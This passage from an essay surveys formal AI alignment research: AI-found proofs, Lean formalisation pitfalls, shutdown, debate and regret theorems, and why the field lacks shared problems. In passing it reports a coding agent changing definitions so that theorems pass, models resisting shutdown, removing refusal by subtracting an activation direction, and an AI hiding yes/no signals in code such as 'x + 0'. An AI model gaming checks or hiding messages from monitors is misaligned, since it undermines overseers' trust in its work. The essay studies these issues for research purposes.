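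In his counterexample, the neuron starts out responding only to 0 + 0, and its output favours the wrong answers. Training weakens the response until the neuron switches off and never changes again. Its weights are then spread equally over all the frequencies, so for p = 101 each of the 50 frequencies has 2 percent. Slightly different starting weights lead to much the same result, so the failure has a positive probability. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted an appendix with stronger versions, including a neuron that stays active but only memorises one sum.

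The statement was exact enough to refute, but its refutation reveals little about typical networks. It was supposed to hold "with probability 1", so even rare exceptions could refute it, and Memana does not calculate how common they are. He stresses that his result shows only that training does not force single frequencies. It would be more useful to know how often a neuron fails to settle on a single frequency, and whether this still happens in a network with many neurons.

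### What cheap proofs change

AI systems have become very good at answering questions like these. In May 2026 an AI disproved the unit distance conjecture in geometry, and in July Levent Alpöge published a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture he had found with Claude Fable 5, as Epoch AI recounts. In August OpenAI solved ten problems whose main results had not advanced for at least a decade. Each solution cost less than $2,000, according to Willison (2026) in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. In November Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis and wrote the proof in Lean. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists 717 named open problems from papers that made substantial use of AI, of which 103 remain fully open.

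An attempt at all eight of Levine's problems would cost $16,000 at OpenAI's price, so money is hardly the obstacle. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) argues that once machines can produce proofs on demand, deciding which questions are worth asking becomes a central part of a mathematician's work. He says a theorem's significance comes from the value people assign to it. That is only partly true in alignment. Researchers can decide that a theorem about shutdown matters to them, but whether it applies to a particular AI system is a matter of fact.

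*Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, an essay written soon after OpenAI announced its model o3, predicted that formal proof would advance especially fast because software can check every attempt, which gives a very clean training signal. It argued that theoretical work could pay off even if powerful AI was near, contrary to what many people in AI safety thought, because once provers were fast, the bottleneck would be posing questions. It urged researchers to agree on formal definitions, to prepare between 100 and 1,000 questions each, and to insist on formal proofs, because models tended to hide the flaws in informal ones.

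The essay's estimate that the field had two or three months to prepare was too short, but its main prediction has come true. Its author, an undergraduate, found the preparation harder than expected. A few weeks of learning Lean showed that nobody had formalised most of the necessary objects, including Nash equilibria and much of computational complexity. The question bank did not exist "because the language to ask the questions doesn't exist yet". The author started a project to formalise the missing objects but soon found it too large for one person.

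A more ambitious proposal is to have AI search for the solutions themselves. It assumes that problems such as corrigibility have solutions that are simple in the way logical induction is. Theorems would single out each solution as nearly unique, and experts could recognise it within a few days. An AI would generate simple mathematical structures that have many short, useful theorems. A theorem would count as useful if it often helped prove or disprove random statements, and people would add further requirements.

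The proposal's author points out that 1 = 2 would score very well on this test, since anything follows from it. Even if the search accepted only true theorems, it would reward structures that are useful in mathematics generally, which may have nothing to do with what people want from an AI. It could also find simple ways to build dangerous AI. Experts would therefore have to do most of the work by recognising a solution, and the history of the shutdown problem suggests that they might not agree on what they were looking for.

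The usual objection to all such plans is that provers don't help with the hard part. On Manifund, a site where people apply for grants, an applicant who wants to formalise existing results in AI safety theory concedes that the field is held back more by a lack of good definitions and conjectures than by a lack of proofs. For example, the applicant writes, researchers do not really have a good mathematical definition of "safe".

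*Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) is more hopeful, suggesting that a model able to work through 175,000 Lean files might be able to do the same for the billions of features inside a neural network. One commenter replied that this depends on whether there is any robust alignment result to find. Alpöge and Claude also had an exact statement to prove and could use Lean to check their proof, but nobody has written a statement that an automated researcher could use to check whether it had understood a network.

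Still, proofs that are easy to get can help people improve their definitions. John Wentworth and David Lorell study "natural latents", which are meant to show when two models that make the same predictions must use concepts that translate into each other. They once thought they had proved that if a random variable approximately captures what two sets of data have in common, some fixed function of the data does so too, with a total error at most a constant C times as large. Other researchers found a flaw in the proof. In 2026 Lorell spent about a month getting language models to write a new one in Lean, with C equal to 1,771. Others soon reduced C to below 7 and showed that it must be more than 2.

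When somebody suggested a stronger version of the theorem, Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample. It also showed that this version failed only because it required one condition to hold exactly, and suggested a weaker version that might be true. This helps with choosing the right statement to prove. But Lorell said his own proof was unfit to write out in prose, and one participant didn't think the result was particularly important to the wider research programme.

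### Whether a formal statement means what its author intended

A proof assistant checks that each step of a proof follows from the definitions and axioms in the file. It cannot check whether the definitions match what the person who wrote them intended.

In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 10 is 0. Suppose all rewards are natural numbers, and someone defines regret backwards by mistake, as the agent's reward minus the best possible reward. Since no agent earns more than the best possible reward, the result is always zero, and Lean will accept a proof that every agent has zero regret.

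Another mistake is to assume conditions that nothing can satisfy. Suppose someone formalises the five requirements for a shutdown button so strictly that no agent can meet them all. They could then prove both that every agent meeting the requirements is safe and that every such agent is unsafe.

The Manifund applicant, a trained mathematician, plans to guard against such errors by writing the definitions and theorem statements without AI. For each result, the applicant would write them first in ordinary mathematical language and then in a Lean file, with the proofs left blank. The file would also contain "sanity check" lemmas, small facts that should hold if the definitions are right. In the first example above, a suitable lemma is that an agent that earns 3 when the best possible reward is 10 has a regret of 7, which Lean would reject. In the second, a suitable lemma is that at least one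 agent meets all five requirements.

AI systems would then fill in most of the proofs, and a tool called Comparator would check that the finished file proves exactly the original statements. This check is needed because the applicant has seen Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, occasionally change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. Lean's public leaderboard for AI provers works similarly, with careful review of each new problem and automatic checking of solutions.

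Independent formalisations also help guard against mistakes in definitions. Before Lorell announced his proof, someone else had formalised the same conjecture without AI. With a little extra code, Lorell's proof established that version too. Two people could still make the same mistake in a definition, but this is much less likely than one person making it.

These methods work best when the statement is far shorter than the proof. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved problems, uses conjectures about integer sequences partly because they are less likely to be formalised wrongly. Anyone can check a sequence's definition by computing its first few terms. Lean's leaderboard favours problems that need at most about a page of new definitions.

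Even when a problem in ordinary mathematics is stated correctly, a proposed solution can answer a different problem. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal models proposed solutions to 21 open problems, and that the researchers who had set the problems accepted ten of the solutions as genuine answers to what they had asked.

Many statements about alignment would be long. A theorem that an AI serves its user, in Kosoy's sense, would need formal definitions of an agent, a user and a utility function, and there are no known values to check these definitions against. Sanity lemmas can rule out some bad definitions, but someone has to think of each lemma. The Manifund applicant also wants to test how well people can spot deliberately misleading formal statements. That skill will matter more if AI systems start writing the statements as well as the proofs.

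## Why researchers have not agreed on shared targets

The eight lines of research ask different questions, and full answers would help developers in different ways:

| Line of research | Formal question | Status | Bridging claim | What a full answer would tell a developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | Can a computable set of prices withstand every efficient trader? | Proved: yes | Reasoning well with limited time means being unexploitable in this sense | How an ideal reasoner's confidence behaves in the long run, but nothing about its goals |
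| Shutdown | Which preferences make an agent obey its off-switch, leave it alone and still work well? | Several exact versions answered; the original requirements conflict | Trained agents have the preferences that the theorems describe | Which preferences to train for |
| Learned preferences and proxies | Does behaviour reveal a reward function, and is an imperfect proxy safe to optimise? | Both no in general | Nothing outside the theorem, such as knowledge about people or limits on training, fills the gap | Which extra assumptions or limits are unavoidable |
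| Regret bounds | Does some algorithm have low regret, by the user's own values, in a broad class of environments? | Proved for narrow classes with a given reward | The formal definition picks out what the user values | That the agent will serve its user well on average while it learns |
| Debate | Can honesty win before a judge with limited resources? | Proved under assumptions about knowledge and stability | People judge simple claims correctly, and training gets near the equilibrium | That most answers are right even when nobody can check them directly |
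| Mechanistic estimation | Can an estimate from a network's weights match sampling at the same cost? | Proved for some random networks; "mechanistic" still undefined | The catastrophe detector recognises real catastrophes | How often a model would cause a rare disaster |
| Guaranteed safety | Is the chance of violating the specification at most p, whatever the world model allows? | Provable for simple systems | The model and specification omit nothing important | That the system stays within an agreed level of risk |
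| Levine's coin problem | How likely is a small trained network to follow the proxy instead of the goal? | Solved for linear policies, open for networks | Large models choose between goals as small ones do | How varied the training data must be |

Most of these questions have an answer in at least some special case. The bridging claims have much less support, and the weak point differs from row to row. Regret bounds and guaranteed safety lack a definition of values. Kosoy's theorems work for any reward that someone writes down, and a verifier can check any specification, but nobody has written down what a user or a society wants. Logical induction and the shutdown theorems depend more on a model of the agent. Thornley proved how agents with certain preferences behave, but only experiments can show whether a trained model has those preferences. Debate, mechanistic estimation and the coin problem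 still need a link to trained networks. Nobody knows whether ordinary training reaches the equilibria in the debate theorems, and the strongest results about networks concern networks that are random or very small.

Negative results have been easier to apply than positive ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers every method that infers preferences from behaviour alone, whether or not the developers' network resembles an ideal agent. A positive theorem gives no guarantee unless its assumptions hold. This is partly why the most conclusive answers in the table, those about preferences and proxies, are mainly about what developers should not rely on.

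### Philosophy before mathematics

One observer recalls that MIRI's staff used to say alignment looks like a programming problem but is more of a mathematical one. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the researchers behind logical induction, thinks people who accept this should go further and see the problem as more philosophical than mathematical. He thinks researchers lack a basic understanding of what minds are, so he doubts that anyone can direct mathematicians to the parts of the problem that matter. He estimates, very roughly, that three times as much alignment research as was done in the past two decades would not come close to a solution. One of his guesses about the cause is that people rarely stay with an unresolved question for years, though he allows that he may be deluded.

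The history of MIRI's agenda is the best evidence for his view. Few of its problems were well-posed, and able mathematicians worked for years to make one vague problem exact and solve it. Researchers in the same tradition are still looking for questions. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen announces a group that includes Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski. He describes its aim as theory that would let people ask "different and more precise questions" about how a superintelligence will behave after it has learned, modified itself and dealt with other agents.

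One can reply that Turing's analysis of the clerk was also philosophy, and it led to a definition that other people could test. The need to do philosophy first doesn't explain why that philosophy hasn't yet produced more such definitions. Part of the reason may be that researchers have no agreed way to tell whether the philosophy is making progress. *Agent foundations* describes the usual picture of science, in which a theory has to match existing observations and gains support by predicting new ones, but nobody has observed a superintelligence. One critic compares the field to string theory because both study things that experiments can't reach.

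A defender answers that Turing didn't need experiments for his 1936 paper, and that people worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone built a quantum computer. The defender adds that researchers today have plenty of experience with agents. Most of that experience is with people, though. Watching human clerks was a good guide for Turing because he wanted to capture exactly what they could do, but watching people is a poorer guide to systems that may think very differently.

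### Ill-defined or intractable

Another explanation is that many of the problems are either too vague to answer or too hard, a view that at least one working mathematician shares. Programs are so varied that mathematicians can prove very little about all of them at once, so they make progress by working where there is more structure. MIRI's work on agents that rewrite themselves needed proofs about programs from the start.

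One example of vagueness is "counterlogicals", which are claims about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. An agent that is a deterministic program may need them to consider an action it won't take. Suppose its code implies that it will turn left, and it evaluates what would happen if it turned right. The assumption that it turns right contradicts something provable, and in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction. The agent could therefore prove from this assumption both that turning right earns a million dollars and that it earns nothing. Researchers need a rule for deciding which consequences should count, but they have not agreed on what properties a good rule would have.

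The holder of this view still thinks progress is possible, and some cases are encouraging. FairBot's cooperation follows from a proof about programs, and the problem of logical uncertainty was vague until Garrabrant and colleagues found a criterion for it. But it is hard to narrow a problem enough to solve it without removing what made it matter. ARC's researchers began by asking how to detect the theft of a diamond when the camera image has been doctored, and their best theorems now concern the average outputs of random networks. Those theorems may eventually help detect the theft, but they don't address the doctored image.

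### Different fears, different theorems

The mathematician alkjash points out in a guide for colleagues that AI safety, unlike the Riemann hypothesis, is more than one problem. Choosing which values an AI should have is partly moral philosophy, while making sure it holds them is a technical problem. Some researchers want superintelligent systems that stay under human control, and others want systems that would treat people well even if control failed. Many believe that only one of these aims is possible, or that only one is ethical.

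People also disagree about whether one company or state will pull far ahead or several will keep each other in check. Someone who expects several may want game theory. Levine describes work by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer on people who delegate a game to AI agents. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask whether the people can change their agents' options and incentives so that no person ends up worse off, without predicting how the agents will play, and they give examples where this is possible. These results are of little use to someone who expects a single system to take over.

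Institutions frame the problem differently too. AISI describes many possible alignment failures as failures of learning, including changed inputs, a badly specified reward and a hidden optimiser inside the model. This leads naturally to questions about how training generalises. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists the core problems as one "orthodox" view of the field sees them. It counts 24 research agendas on the difficulty of specifying values but only six on the difficulty of corrigibility. Kosoy leaves corrigibility out of her criterion.

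Different fears explain why alignment has several targets, but not why researchers have settled so few of them. Cryptographers also have several targets, with separate definitions of security for encryption and for digital signatures, but they broadly agree on each. In alignment, even people who fear the same failure ask different questions. Soares, Hadfield-Menell, Thornley and Nayebi all worried about agents that resist being switched off, but they and their colleagues produced four different formal problems.

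### Networks that resist theory

Formal work might also be failing to converge because modern networks are hard to analyse formally. Older learning theory used the number of adjustable parameters to explain why a model that fits its training data also does well on new data. A model with few enough parameters can't simply memorise the data. Levine cites two findings that defeat this explanation. Large networks can fit their training data perfectly even when the labels are assigned at random. And a two-layer network needs at most 2n + d parameters to fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For 1,000 pictures of 100 pixels, 2,100 parameters are enough to memorise any set of labels. Networks used in practice have far more than that, so counting parameters can't explain why they do well on new pictures.

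Resolution notes that some reinforcement learning algorithms have asymptotic safety guarantees, but that there are none for neural networks or any other kind of learner that could plausibly reach human-level ability. It also observes that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how deep learning works at the largest scale. The coin problem is unsolved even for a network with two hidden units.

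*What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?* answers this kind of pessimism with the history of science. The world once seemed too complicated to predict, but people found simple systems, such as the planets and low-friction surfaces, and extended their knowledge from there.

Deep linear networks may be a system of this kind. They multiply their input by several tables of weights in turn, with no other operation in between. For suitable starting weights, as Levine explains, such a network learns each pattern in the data independently. If a pattern has strength s and the network has so far learned an amount a of it, then with two tables of weights and suitable units of time, a grows at the rate

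2a(s − a).

Learning is slow while a is tiny, fastest when a is half of s, and slow again as a approaches s. If a starts at 0.001, the network has half-learned a pattern of strength 2 at time 1.9 and a pattern of strength 1 at time 3.5. The training error therefore falls in steps, and theorists can calculate their order and timing in advance.

Other researchers have proved that some two-layer networks with nonlinear units also learn in stages when the right answer depends on only a few of the inputs. Nobody has such an exact account for the networks companies use. Even so, large models contain some simple structure. In several public chat models, researchers found a single direction in the internal activations that controls whether the model refuses a request. They could turn refusal on by adding this direction and off by subtracting it.

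The comparison with planets is reasonable but doesn't settle much. The laws that worked for planets also turned out to work for cannonballs, but laws of simple networks may fail for large ones, just as ARC's estimates for random networks lost their advantage over sampling as the networks got deeper.

### Experiments that pay off sooner

Many researchers would rather not wait to find out whether alignment can be reduced to well-posed mathematical questions. *Recommendations for technical AI safety research directions*, a list of open problems from Anthropic's Alignment Science team, starts from what research people can do today that AI developers will find useful for making future systems safe, so a problem can belong on the list without an exact success criterion.

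Work on shutdown offers good evidence for this approach. Google DeepMind's researchers stopped three leading models from resisting shutdown by giving them clearer instructions, a fix no theorem had suggested. Leike also moved towards this approach, from a sketch of a formal proof to automated audits. Some theorists accept part of the argument. Gillen writes that his team's work and most other AI safety work are unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he considers slowing the race towards it a higher priority.

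Resolution replies that most of the AI companies' alignment methods are reactive. They work, but they give developers little insight into when they will stop working. Resolution also argues that safety research at the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical, and that urgent work on current systems tends to draw people away from other research. An experiment on today's models can't by itself answer the first objection, which is about models that don't exist yet. But Resolution has yet to show that theory can do better.

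Of these explanations, the trade-off between solvable problems and problems that matter seems to account for the most, because some form of it appears in nearly every row of the table. The philosophical explanation best fits the lack of a definition of values. The difficulty of developing theory for neural networks matters most where definitions already exist.

### Prizes and problem lists

Several people have tried to create shared targets. The Millennium Prizes offer $1 million each for problems that mathematicians had already stated exactly. In 2022, people concerned about AI discussed a similar prize for alignment, but four years later no such prize seems to exist.

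A later proposal would have paid $10 million for a proof that alignment is impossible. Its author compared this to the Manhattan Project's calculation of whether the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, which would have given everyone a reason to stop if it had shown that it would. A proof that alignment is impossible might likewise persuade governments to stop, and if no proof existed, nobody would have to pay. When others pointed out that such prizes normally reward a proof in either direction, the author agreed to include proofs that alignment is possible.

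The participants soon turned to defining alignment, which the author expected to be harder than raising the money. One participant suggested, roughly, that an AI is aligned if its continued existence never leads to conditions that humans can't survive. Another replied that an AI could cause a catastrophe and cease to exist within a year, while an AI that made the Earth uninhabitable in a trillion years might still count as a good outcome. A third doubted that even a valid proof would change much, since the head of an AI company could always say that one of the proof's assumptions didn't apply.

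The author later suggested the narrower problem of whether some procedure, given full access to an AI system, can extract the complete criteria by which the system will choose actions for all possible inputs. This problem is still underspecified. The code of a deterministic system already determines what it does on every input, so copying the code would be a correct answer unless someone specifies what form the criteria should take. If people have to be able to read the criteria, the problem also needs a definition of "read".

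Another proposal was to divide alignment into two parts so that most of it would become ordinary computer science, which many people could work on together. The first part would be an algorithm that takes any exactly defined rule for scoring strings of text and finds a string that scores at least as well, on average, as the best that any person or organisation could produce. The second would be to express human values as such a rule. The first part isn't yet mathematics because it refers to what people can do, though the proposal's author suggested comparing the algorithm with circuits of a given size instead. The author conceded that the second part may be almost as hard as the whole problem.

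In 2026 one researcher tried, with an AI model's help, to reduce each of the field's main open problems to a proposition in Lean. This forced some useful distinctions, such as between whether an AI preserves people's ability to correct it and whether the official channel for corrections is the one that really controls it. But the propositions linking the problems to safety were mostly axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. A reader of the code found that one theorem, supposedly about debate, consisted of simple inequalities between whole numbers, with variable names taken from debate. The researcher agreed that the theorem's name was misleading and explained that the axioms were hypotheses for people to check.

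The organisers of an open problems list for ODYSSEY, a conference on the mathematics of alignment, had a more modest aim. ILIAD planned the conference for more than a hundred people in Berkeley in August 2025. In *contributing to an open problems list*, Kumar (2025) asked members of a mailing list on guaranteed safe AI for problems, whether specific or broad. ARC had already submitted questions about heuristic arguments, and the organisers had research directions from a group that studies causal incentives. They planned to add singular learning theory and scalable oversight, among other topics.

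Quinn Dougherty replied that such a list was hard to write for guaranteed safe AI, because much of the work was basic engineering that would make dull open problems. Dougherty did offer one conceptual problem, which is to define when a program carries no hidden message. Two programs that always give the same output can still differ in how they are written or run, so the choice between them can be a signal. An AI that writes code could use "x + 0" to mean yes and "x" to mean no.

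Dougherty's draft definition required the two programs to have the same meaning, number of symbols and number of steps, and required that either both or neither ignore any of their inputs. That rules out the signal above. But "a + b" and "b + a" would normally pass all these tests, so the choice between them can still signal yes or no. Dougherty called the draft unsatisfying for another reason, having found no example of a message in the everyday sense that would fit its definition of a hidden channel.

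No finished list from ODYSSEY seems to have appeared. Levine's repository, which came a year later, is the closest thing to one, but one mathematician and two AI models selected its problems, and the field has not adopted them as common goals.

Funders have mostly given grants, which don't require anyone to define a solution in advance. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions for the first round of its Alignment Project. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, based on criteria including relevance and feasibility. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the group can also spend its grant on finding obstacles that show why alignment is hard. This serves part of the impossibility prize's purpose without requiring everyone to agree on a theorem beforehand.

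### Does anyone need to agree?

Research often starts without an agreed question. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) says that most of the important parts of modern mathematical research involve "figuring out what the question actually is" and building a framework for answering it. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture only after William Thurston had found a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had invented a new kind of dynamics to describe how they change.

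*First Proof* deliberately tests AI systems on the last and best-specified stage of research. Mathematicians took its ten questions from their own work and had already proved the answers but not published them. In February 2026, the best public systems struggled with many of the questions when given one attempt. Tao (2026) reports in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that on a second set, which used models available in late May, at least one of four systems produced an acceptable solution to seven of the ten problems, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars each. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a third set, in which each system had 24 hours for all ten problems and could lose marks for wrong solutions, because somebody has to spend time reading them. In every set, a mathematician had found both the question and the answer beforehand, so these tests don't show whether AI systems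 could do the part of alignment research where people are most stuck.

Tao also gives a reason not to expect early agreement. After someone proves and explains a result, other mathematicians still have to absorb it, restate it at its natural level of generality and connect it to the rest of the subject. Tao considers this the slowest stage and the one least suited to AI, because it requires broad agreement among people. The definitions of computability and secure encryption won acceptance partly because researchers proposed several definitions and then proved them equivalent. Alignment researchers could not make a similar comparison if they all adopted one definition at the start.

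Partial formalisations can also make up for each other's gaps. Resolution hopes to use learning theory to work out when to intervene in training, and methods such as debate to work out what behaviour to aim for. It wants the people working on both in one organisation, because groups that exchange ideas only every six months would have few chances to do so before superintelligence arrives. The researchers don't have to agree on everything. When Gillen's team joined, it said that this did not mean it endorsed all of Resolution's other work.

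Partial results can be combined only if the conclusion of one theorem meets the assumptions of the next, and at present it often doesn't. Nayebi's multi-round guarantee requires scores that are nearly right in every possible history. Debate might supply the scores, but its theorem allows a small fraction of wrong answers, and an agent that maximises its score would tend to seek out the histories where a mistake raises it. Similarly, low average regret is compatible with a small chance of catastrophe that a safety specification might forbid.

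Researchers could work on these mismatches without first agreeing on what alignment is, but they would have to agree on narrower matters, such as whether a bound on errors covers every case or only the average. Some common ground already exists, since Kosoy and Dalrymple's group both describe an uncertain world by a set of probability distributions. A theorem about learning such sets could therefore help people who build world models for verification.
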